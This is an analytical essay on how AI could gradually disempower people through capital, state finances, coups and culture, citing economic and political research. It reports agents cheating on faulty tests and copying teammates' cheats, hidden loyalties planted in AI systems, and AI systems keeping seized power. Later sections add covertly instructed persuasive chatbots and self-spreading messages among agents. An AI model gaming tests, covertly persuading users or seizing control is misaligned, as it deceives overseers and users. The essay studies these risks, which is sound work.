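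The comparison with pensioners holds only as long as people run the legal system or AI systems run it faithfully. Workers have reason to protect pensioners because pensioners are their parents and because they expect to grow old themselves. AI systems might not share these reasons. In *Dos capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it unwise to assume that today's property rights would survive a change this large. AI systems might agree to respect each other's property but take people's, much as stronger groups have often taken the property of wealthy groups with little power. He accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusions follow from their premises, but rejects the premises that people keep their capital and the power to enforce their claims to it.

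Pensioners also show that people can own something without controlling it. A pensioner with dementia may own a house and some shares while a guardian makes every decision about them. This usually works because a judge can read the accounts and replace a dishonest guardian. If AI systems managed people's property in ways that no person could follow, only another AI system could do the judge's job.

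### How 1% could overtake 99%

Suppose people hold 99% of the world's wealth and it grows by 5% a year, while AI systems direct the other 1%, which grows by 15%. With continuous growth, the two are equal when

99e^(0.05t) = e^(0.15t), so t = ln 99 / 0.10 ≈ 46 years.

People would be about ten times as rich by then as at the start. After another 46 years they would hold 1% of all wealth but be 99 times as rich as at the start. Their disempowerment would be purely relative, and it would happen without anyone taking anything from anyone else.

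The difference in growth rates matters more than the starting shares. If AI systems started with 0.1% of wealth, they would need 69 years to catch up with people. If they started with 1% but their wealth grew only two percentage points faster than people's, they would need 230 years.

People would probably not accept 5% for decades when they could earn 15% by investing in the faster-growing businesses, as pension funds do today. AI systems would then direct that money too. But if the owners could still withdraw it or dismiss the systems, people would own 100% of the world's wealth throughout. The calculation would then describe how quickly they delegated control of their wealth, which they could still take back.

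For owners to lose control of AI-directed wealth, the systems would first have to keep most of the returns. A fund that earns 15% and pays out 10% grows by only 5%, no faster than everything else. The owners would also have to be unable to withdraw the money or replace the system, either because the law treated the system as an owner or because they couldn't tell what it was doing. The system would also have to pursue aims its owners didn't share, since a system that reinvests everything on their behalf still serves them. Finally, courts and police would have to uphold the arrangement, or at least be unable to undo it.

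Wealth could come close to meeting these conditions without any new law on AI ownership. A charitable foundation, for example, has trustees and a stated purpose but no shareholders. American law generally requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel observe that such a minimum would matter little if returns were very high. A foundation earning 15% would still grow by about 10% a year. If its trustees approved whatever their AI adviser proposed, as the tired caseworker in the benefit office did, no person would in practice be directing the money. The trustees could still dismiss the adviser, but only if they noticed a reason to.

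Mowshowitz thinks AI systems would end up with nearly all capital if the law let them own it, because they would be the best investors. He also thinks an economy run by AI systems would work badly if they couldn't own anything. The first claim is plausible if the systems can keep their profits, but the second is doubtful, since trading software already buys and sells huge quantities of shares without owning any. Millidge sees little economic reason to build AI systems that pursue long-term goals of their own, because customers want systems that do as they are told. He expects some to appear anyway through mistakes, malice or gradual increases in autonomy. If he is right about the incentives, governments could forbid AI systems from owning property with little economic loss, and doing so early would be easier than confiscating large fortunes later.

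### What the labour share shows so far

Workers' share of American income is at a record low, though the figure depends on the measure. In the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms, government and some other employers, pay and benefits made up 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). On a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the country, in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026), and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which that share was below half.

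Most of the fall in U.S. workers' share of income came before current AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that their share in the nonfarm business sector was 66.2% at the end of 1960, has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, and was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. The drop below that range is recent enough for AI to have contributed, but economists have many other explanations for the longer decline, including weaker unions, foreign competition, more powerful companies and an ageing population. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) adds that changes in how businesses record their income may explain part of it.

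Employers as a whole still need people. In the second quarter of 2026, output in the nonfarm business sector rose by 1.7% and hours worked by 0.3%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *q2 productivity and costs release* (2026). Companies produced more with about the same amount of work, and AI is one possible reason.

Studies of the jobs most exposed to AI have found more worrying but mixed results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) found almost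 no effect on pay or hours in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark. The two results are compatible, because a company can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. Both studies cover a period when AI could do much less than it can now, so neither is strong evidence about the next few years.

A falling labour share would be weak evidence of lost control even if AI were causing all of it. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If the share falls from 60% to 50% while output per worker rises from 100 to 150, the wage rises from 60 to 75. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the technology that lowered it also raised output. Their estimate assumes competitive markets. If the share fell because companies used market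 power to keep more for themselves, workers have lost out.

More importantly, the labour share measures who receives income, not who makes decisions. The income that American workers have lost since 1960 has gone mostly to the people who own shares, buildings and businesses. This has made some people more powerful than others and could affect politics, but it hasn't transferred power from people to AI systems. The labour share can also stay the same while workers lose all their leverage, as in the last two rows of the table, or rise because rich people pay for concerts.

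Two other figures would be better warning signs. One is how long electricity, food and transport systems would keep running if their workers stopped working. The other is how much wealth is held in funds and companies whose AI managers no person can dismiss. Neither figure appears in the national accounts.

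## What automation does to the state's dependence on its citizens

People who lose their economic power may also lose political power if governments treat them decently mainly because they need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Rulers can't get everything they need from citizens by force, so they offer courts, schools or the vote in return. AI could give them less reason to do so. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed".

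The argument is easier to examine as a calculation. Suppose people demand a right, and a selfish ruler can grant it, repress them or ignore them. Granting it costs him C, and repression costs him R. If he ignores them, there is a probability p that they stop cooperating, which costs him D. He grants the right only if

C < R and C < pD.

Automation lowers D, because the state can run without people who stop cooperating. It probably lowers R too, because machines can watch and police a crowd cheaply. Its effect on p is less clear. Duvenaud thinks activism would be the only way left for people without jobs to influence the government, and that no government could tolerate constant road blockades by 30% or 40% of the population. He therefore expects more protest to bring more repression. Governments would also have less reason to let people move around freely, because people would no longer have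 to get to work.

How much a ruler loses by granting a right depends on the right. If AI made the economy many times richer, feeding and housing everyone would cost a ruler very little, but he could still lose his job in a free election. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect people to lose political rights than to starve.

Being needed has never been enough to win rights. People gain bargaining power when they can withhold something together. Plantation owners depended completely on slaves, and foreigners with few political rights do over nine-tenths of the work in Qatar. In both cases, workers have little chance of withholding their labour together, because the authorities can punish or deport anyone who organises.

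### What governments need people for

In rich countries, taxes on personal income and social security contributions bring in about half of government revenue, and taxes on company profits bring in about an eighth. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI, borrow a formula for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of the whole economy:

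(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how sharply taxed work shrinks as tax rates rise. With ε = 1, a government can raise up to 37.5% of national income from workers who earn 60% of it, but only 9% from workers who earn 10%. If the economy also grew tenfold, that 9% would be worth more than twice the original 37.5%. So the government wouldn't necessarily get less money from workers, but it would get most of its money from somewhere else.

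Governments also need officials, who have some discretion. A tax inspector can give a struggling shopkeeper another month, and a police officer can let someone off with a warning. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to replace such people partly for good reasons, since AI systems work around the clock, apply rules consistently and don't take bribes. Rulers would also like AI systems because an obedient one doesn't build a following of its own. Citizens might get quicker decisions and less petty corruption, but they would lose the chance to appeal to an official's sympathy. If AI systems also wrote and interpreted the law, people might need another AI system to work out their rights.

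Most people pay their taxes and obey the law without being forced to, because they think the rules are fair or that others obey them too. No government has ever had enough police to manage without this cooperation. AI could make surveillance so cheap that governments would need much less cooperation, and might let them stop protests before they start.

Armies will probably be harder to automate than tax offices. In the war in Ukraine, drones came to cause most casualties, yet both armies remained short of soldiers.

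### Soldiers who won't shoot

Soldiers and police officers restrain a government because they can refuse particular orders. They also come from the population, so a government that mistreats their families risks losing their loyalty.

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, East Germany, and the security forces didn't shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the government found other commanders who would. One refusal rarely stops a determined government, though it can delay an order or warn other people.

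Suppose a plot needs fifty commanders, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all fifty obey is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%.

If fifty copies of one AI system replace the commanders, and the system has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all fifty obey is about 95%, because the copies will probably all make the same choice. This exaggerates the contrast with human commanders, who watch each other and tend to change sides together. But a plotter can test an AI system privately beforehand, whereas sounding out fifty generals would likely lead to arrest.

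Copying could also make refusal more reliable. If developers successfully trained a system to refuse orders to fire on peaceful crowds, every copy would refuse, including those that replaced generals who would have obeyed. Automation therefore moves the power to refuse from thousands of soldiers to the few people who decide how the AI system behaves.

### Armies, schools and the vote

Tilly, the historian whom Kulveit and colleagues cite for the bargaining argument, thought European rulers conceded rights largely because they needed people and money for war. Some countries fit this well. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and gave most men the vote in 1909, after campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote". Britain's electorate almost tripled in 1918, when Parliament gave the vote to nearly all adult men and most women over 30. The United States lowered the voting age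 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

The link between military service and voting rights is weaker in other countries. Prussia adopted conscription in 1814 but kept giving richer men more voting power until 1918. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving in an army.

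The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think that rulers extended the vote mainly because they feared revolution. A ruler who promises to help the poor can break the promise once the threat has passed, but if the poor can vote, they can enforce it. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many members of the elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians who had to please more people would build sewers instead of handing out favours. Moral argument and party rivalry also mattered. In 1867, for example, Britain's Conservatives passed a larger reform than the one they had helped to defeat a year earlier.

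These explanations have different implications for AI. If people won the vote because elites feared revolution, cheap surveillance threatens their right to vote even if workers are still useful. If elites extended the vote because they gained from better government, they might keep elections after automation, since they would still want clean water and honest courts. Duvenaud attributes democracy to competition between states rather than moral progress, but the historical record is too mixed to support choosing one over the other.

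The evidence on schools is weaker still. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states educated people because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers, and that this helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations later. But Agustina Paglayan, whom they cite, has found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling to teach obedience after civil wars. In many countries, most children were at school well before democracy arrived. In Britain, by contrast, Parliament gave many working men the vote in 1867, three years before it set up a national system of elementary schools. The need for educated workers probably helped widen political rights in some countries, but it doesn't explain why governments first built schools.

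### What oil does to democracy

Oil provides a better test, because some governments already get much of their money from it rather than from taxing people's work. Political scientists call these rentier states. If the bargaining argument is right, they should be less democratic than similar countries without oil.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross tested this on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and allowed for income, religion, earlier political history and membership of the OECD, a group of rich industrial countries. Oil lowered the scores of states as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points. It also seemed to lower scores more in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points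 if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many people and bring governments little money that is easy to collect, had no such effect.

Ross also tried to find out why oil had this effect. When he added a measure of how much governments relied on ordinary taxes, the effect of oil shrank by only 17%, so the lack of taxation, at least as he measured it, seems to be a fairly small part of the explanation. Oil states also spent more on their armed forces.

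Oil states differ from other states in ways that are hard to measure, such as their colonial history, and these differences could explain Ross's results. When he controlled for every fixed difference between countries, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. To address this problem, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past in a 2011 study, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no sign that resources made states less democratic, and judged that resources had helped or left unharmed 45 of the 53 states that relied on them.

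Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Oil states can become more democratic even if oil slows the change, so they have to be compared with states without oil. Most of the two centuries of data were also irrelevant, because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s a few foreign companies took most of the profit. Then governments across the developing world seized the oil fields or renegotiated the contracts.

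The timing fits this account well. Between 1940 and 1980, states with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, states without oil became democratic more than twice as often as states with oil, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only the larger producers as oil states.

Other researchers still disagree. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined many earlier studies and found that oil tends to go with less democracy, but that the link varies between regions. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that researchers have mistaken particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. Ross's own figures give them some support, since the effect of oil fell by about 60%, though it didn't disappear, when he treated the Arabian Peninsula separately. Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil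 "Rents" and Political Development*, think the question is unresolved because researchers measure oil profits badly. A barrel that sells for $80 yields far more profit if it costs $10 to extract than if it costs $70.

The evidence more consistently suggests that oil does little harm to established democracies, which matters a great deal for AI. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found that windfalls had no effect on democracies' political systems. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared each of 12 countries that had found oil with a weighted mix of similar countries that hadn't. Most became less democratic in the long run than their comparison group, but those that were already very democratic did not.

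Norway, the usual example, had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials and a critical press, before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. It now saves most of the proceeds in a fund worth over $300,000 per person and spends only a small part each year. On the whole, oil seems to do more to keep existing dictators in power than to create new ones.

### How far AI is like oil

Norway has remained a good democracy even though around 30% of the state's revenue comes from oil rather than from its citizens' work. This is less reassuring about AI than it looks, because the state still needs Norwegians to pay high taxes, staff the ministries and serve in the army. No country has ever tested whether a democracy can survive when the state doesn't need its citizens for anything.

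AI differs from oil in three other ways. It could replace the soldiers and officials whom even the richest oil states still need. It won't run out, so governments wouldn't share Saudi Arabia's reason for preparing its people for other work. And most countries would have to buy it from American or Chinese companies, which would make them more like the oil producers of the 1950s, when foreign firms took most of the profit. Andersen and Ross found no political harm from oil in that period. The governments of countries that buy AI would not have an easy income of their own, though the countries might be poor.

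Rentier states don't all treat their people alike. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had the same ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Irwin and colleagues write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the generosity of rulers like Oman's to the threat of revolt. Still, Omanis got clinics without gaining the power to replace their sultan. This fits the calculation at the start of this section for a rich ruler who fears his people a little, and surveillance could remove that fear.

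### Rule by a few, or by nobody

If governments stopped needing their citizens, a few people might rule through AI systems, or nobody might rule at all. These outcomes have different causes and remedies, though writers on AI often treat them as one. A president with a loyal robot army still chooses where the country goes, while a parliament that passes whatever its AI advisers draft, because rival states do the same, chooses very little. Duvenaud mainly fears the second outcome. He expects voters to keep electing politicians who promise to leave humans in charge, but he expects competition between states to prevent those politicians from doing so.

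Coups have always needed many people's help, or at least their inaction. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could let a few people take power without either. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which might survive their sale to an army and pass to later systems they helped build. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and attack computer networks.

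They recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and prevent any one person from directing many advanced systems alone. Governments could also buy military AI from several companies, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems wouldn't give someone control of the whole army. These precautions are sensible, and most would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. But a head of state who wanted a coup would be in charge of many of the people enforcing the precautions.

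A coup of this kind might leave no human in control. Someone who takes over a country with AI systems has to trust them, because he has dismissed or frightened off the people who could have checked them. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that this would make it very easy for disloyal systems to keep the power for themselves. Even loyal systems would make millions of decisions that he couldn't follow. Duvenaud points out that kings who once had absolute power ended up as figureheads. The comparison is imperfect, because kings lost power largely to parliaments whose taxes they needed. This ruler would need nobody's taxes, and would be more likely to lose power to the AI systems he relied on for information.

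A coup might also prevent rule by nobody. The same commenter notes that if AI systems seized a country and then handed it to the person who had asked for it, they would have shown that they follow instructions. A dictator without rivals at home could keep some decisions for himself without losing much. One who ruled the whole world would also face no competition from other states, so he could slow automation if it threatened him. Almost everyone else would still have lost any say in the future.

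The two dangers can call for opposite policies. Putting all advanced AI in one government project would reduce the competition that pushes states to delegate, but it would make a coup much easier. Spreading it among many companies and countries would do the reverse. Requiring several independent people to approve the most important uses of AI would help against both, provided they had time to understand what they were approving.

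### Keeping governments dependent

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the loss of this dependence "the intelligence curse", after the resource curse that oil is supposed to bring. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, they argue that governments and companies will stop investing in ordinary people once AI earns them more than people do. With no jobs to rise through, people would stay in the social position they held when AI took over the work. To keep people useful, Drago and Laine propose building AI that makes workers more productive and that individuals can control themselves. They also want to strengthen democratic institutions before the money from AI arrives.

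The second half of this remedy has better support than the first. AI that helps workers keeps them useful only while they add something the AI can't do alone. But rich countries already spend around 8% of national income on public pensions, partly because retired people vote. Votes can replace economic usefulness as a reason for the state to support people, as long as officials count the votes honestly and soldiers respect the result.

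Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a charge on the use of AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token. If a customer's use costs $1 and the tax is 10%, the company would pay the government 10 cents. Only final consumers' use would count, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. The cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens. If it couldn't check the number from the outside, it would apply a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's inner workings. The country where people use the AI would get the money, even if the model ran abroad, so poorer countries would benefit too.

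Irwin and colleagues discuss the objections that such a tax would discourage innovation, that powerful countries could block it, and that taxing computing operations might work better. A block is realistic, since Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025 after the United States broke off trade talks over it. The tax would also miss people who run freely available models on their own machines, because they don't buy tokens. Revenue could be unstable too. If the price of a token fell by 90%, people would have to buy ten times as many to raise the same revenue. Exempting business use would leave most of the economy untaxed if AI-run companies came to trade mainly with each other.

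A token tax has a deeper problem if the aim is to keep governments dependent on their citizens, because it gives governments money that they don't have to raise from people's work. For countries that import AI, the tax would have much the same effect as seizing the oil fields had in the 1970s, which is when Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hold back democracy. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, while they still have reason to care about citizens. This is good advice, but sharing out the money would then depend on democracy, which the tax would do little to protect.

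A government could make itself more dependent on its citizens by paying the money directly to them and then having to tax it back. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Two years later Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount, but in most years the legislature has refused to pay it.

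## How AI could change culture without people steering the change

Voters can protect their interests only if they can work out what they want. What they want depends heavily on their culture, meaning the beliefs, values, habits and arts they learn from each other. Nobody has ever been in charge of culture, but until recently people created nearly all of it, chose what to repeat and taught it to their children. AI systems now do some of the creating, choosing and teaching.

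### How ideas survive

In 1854 an American naval expedition under Isaac Strain got lost in the Darien jungle of Panama, and several of the men died. The Cuna people had lived well in the same forest for centuries. Strain's men were no less intelligent, but they didn't know which fruits were safe or how to make fishhooks and canoes from local materials.

No single Cuna had worked all this out. People tried different methods, others copied those that seemed to work, and groups with better methods were more likely to survive. This process, cultural evolution, can improve a canoe over generations without anyone understanding why the design works. But it favours whatever spreads, which can include things that aren't good for people, such as a chain letter that spreads because it frightens them.

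Kulveit and colleagues argue that lasting ideas have had a limit on how harmful they can be, because they have needed living people to carry them. Suppose each person who holds an idea passes it to *c* of their own children and *r* other people, on average. The number of holders grows from one generation to the next if

c + r > 1.

The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had *c* = 0, so each member had to bring in at least one outsider. They managed this in early nineteenth-century America and had several thousand members at their peak, but recruitment then dwindled, and only a handful remain. An idea that ruins its holders usually lowers both numbers, since they have fewer surviving children and set an unattractive example. Communities that adopt such ideas also tend to lose out to their neighbours.

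Cultures have depended on people to survive and spread. That helps explain why no culture has led everyone to starve themselves, but it never guaranteed that a culture would be good for people. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries, but they still grew up to have daughters and bind their daughters' feet. An idea can also do most of its harm to people who don't hold it, as Nazism did.

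### Carriers that don't need to eat

If AI systems also store and repeat ideas, each person or machine that holds an idea might pass it to *m* AI systems as well. The idea then spreads if *c* + *r* + *m* > 1. It could keep spreading even if it harmed people so badly that *c* and *r* fell to zero, as long as *m* stayed above 1.

For now, though, AI systems depend on people. A culture that killed the engineers who run power stations would soon lose the AI systems that carry it. The old limit on how much a culture can harm people therefore disappears only if AI systems can run the economy without people, so this part of the argument depends on the earlier parts about work.

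Selection could change much sooner. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to favour ideas that they can easily understand and pass on. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 could take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. This suggests that Llama learned the character from those texts, but moody computers are also common in science fiction, so it may have learned it from older stories. The harm was small, and companies now usually train their chatbots not to behave this way.

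AI could also speed up cultural change. A person might test a few versions of a slogan, while an AI system can produce thousands and keep whichever gets the best response. People took decades to become wary of spam and social media propaganda, and faster change would give them less time to learn about each new trick.

### How much of the web AI writes

Estimates of AI's share of online text range from a tenth to three quarters, mostly because researchers count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages in all languages from a public web archive and is corrected for errors made by the AI-detection software.

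Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found AI text in only 10% of a July 2026 sample of 10,000 English pages. They used one of the same detectors, but they counted only pages with significant signs of AI authorship and didn't correct for AI text that the detector missed. Many of the pages were also older than ChatGPT. Among those published since its release, the share was over a third, close to the 35% that Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found among new websites by mid-2025.

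Estimates for articles and commercial pages are higher. The marketing agency Graphite found that AI has written most of the text in about half of new English articles since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). *SlopShape* (2026), a study of AI-written company blogs, cites an estimate by the firm Ahrefs that about three quarters of newly crawled pages involve some AI. Those pages could include drafts that a person wrote and AI tidied up.

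AI's share of new writing has probably levelled off only among articles. Graphite found that it was holding steady at half there, which Axios took as a sign that the spread of AI text had levelled off. If AI wrote a constant half of all new pages, and new pages appeared at a steady rate, its share of all existing pages would rise more slowly each year as it approached half. Visokay and colleagues instead found that this share rose faster, by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. AI text is therefore probably still spreading in kinds of writing that Graphite didn't count, such as the websites of small businesses.

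Much of this text may have few readers. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of dog walkers and roofing contractors, but on 11.6% of pages from the best connected, such as Wikimedia's and the European Union's. People also wrote 86% of the pages that ranked highest in Google's search results, according to eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*. AI text therefore probably makes up a much smaller share of the web pages people read than of all web pages. But these figures exclude chatbots' answers, and 24% of American adults use a chatbot every day.

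AI text also differs in content. Dolezal and colleagues found that websites with AI text were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other websites were, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. But on a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity was only 0.07 for AI text and 0.05 for the rest, so neither group was close to uniform. AI text is also most common on commercial pages, which tend to be cheerful and repetitive even when people write them. The researchers found no significant evidence that the web had become less accurate or that writing styles had become more alike as AI text spread, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed thought that individual styles were disappearing.

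### From wording to opinions

Words that AI models overuse, such as "delve" and "testament", are more than twice as common on web pages as they were in early 2023. This could be because AI writes more of the pages, so speech is a better test of whether people's own language has changed. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a study of unscripted conversation on science and technology podcasts, found that most AI-associated words had become moderately more common since 2022. People may have picked them up from AI, but many were already becoming more common before then, so AI models may instead have exaggerated an existing trend.

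A shift in political opinion would matter far more than a shift in vocabulary, and AI can be very persuasive in experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These methods had more effect than using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the person. They worked by getting the models to use more information, but they also made the models' claims less accurate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

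People in such studies have usually agreed to discuss politics, which most chatbot users rarely discuss. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept the ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

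Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation about 21%.

The hidden effect was so small partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Passing remarks also seem to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as users with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further.

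The comparison slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. In another test in the same study, a chatbot's favourable account of social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations at first but by 0.101 three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times as large as the hidden persuasion's effect.

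Small effects could still matter if they accumulated. A push of 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks would add up to 2.2 standard deviations in ten years, enough to transform public opinion on almost anything. Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys showed no clear sign of accumulation, though eight weeks is too short to rule it out. Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, which gives companies a commercial reason not to make chatbots persuasive in this way.

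A company that secretly instructs its chatbot to persuade people is steering cultural change, so its success would concentrate control instead of taking it away from humans altogether. A better example of unsteered change would be a slant that nobody chose, and that all the popular chatbots shared because they had learned from similar text. Users couldn't avoid this slant by switching to a competitor. An experiment comparing a secretly instructed chatbot with an ordinary one couldn't detect it either, because the ordinary chatbot would have the same slant.

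### What AI agents copy from each other

AI agents increasingly exchange messages and files that no person reads, whereas a conversation with a chatbot at least includes a person. Habits can spread quickly from one agent to another.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. An agent could report the fault, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. This rose to 94% when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that an automatic check had accepted the result. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated.

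Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. The share reached only 12% in networks where honest agents warned the others that the test was faulty.

But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, new agents received only notes from earlier agents. They cheated slightly more often when the notes came from agents who had seen a successful cheat than when they came from agents who hadn't (39% against 32%). One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test every time, even when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. This behavior looks more like copying within a task than culture, which has to outlast the task.

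Ideas can last longer if agents write them down. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, had agents meet in pairs, exchange messages and then lose all memory of the meeting except what they had put in their files. The researchers used another AI model to rewrite a set of messages repeatedly, keeping those that spread best. If a message has a probability *p* of infecting an agent at each meeting, it tends to spread exponentially when each infected agent meets more than

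1/p

others. With *p* = 0.2, for example, an agent would have to meet more than five.

Some messages kept spreading while their meaning changed. One began as a claim that AI agents owed their existence to American technology and should support American dominance. After several retellings, it had become a note that agents depend on computers running Linux. Nobody planned this. Each agent reworded the idea, and the parts that other agents would repeat survived.

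Harmful messages generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of them. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, which seems right. They bred the messages to spread, so their results don't show how often such ideas would arise on their own. And people can warn agents only about kinds of ideas they know to look for.

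### Was culture already out of control?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks culture began to go wrong long before AI. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures stay useful only if there are many of them, bad ones die out, and they don't change too fast. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and when one drifted into harmful customs, war, famine or disease soon gave its neighbours the advantage. Since then, a single global elite culture has absorbed most of them. Wealth and peace let failing cultures survive, and activists change customs quickly for reasons that have little to do with survival.

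Hanson accepts that technology and business are still improving fast, because a firm can try something new without asking everyone else to join in. He worries about norms that are hard for one person to change, such as those around marriage and children. His main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects the world's population and economy to shrink eventually, and insular religious groups like the Amish to take over within a few centuries. The Amish double in number about every 20 years. At that rate, today's roughly 400,000 Amish would become 13 billion in 300 years, but only if nearly all their children stayed and they could find enough land.

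*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a blog post based partly on an interview with Hanson, raises doubts about his argument. Hanson's forecast that innovation will stop relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. The post also says there is something circular in trying to save cherished values from natural selection by bringing natural selection back.

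The fertility evidence is ambiguous too. Birth rates are low in South Korea, Iran and Italy, which differ widely in religion and politics. All three may have copied the same elite, or contraception, longer schooling and expensive housing may have similar effects everywhere.

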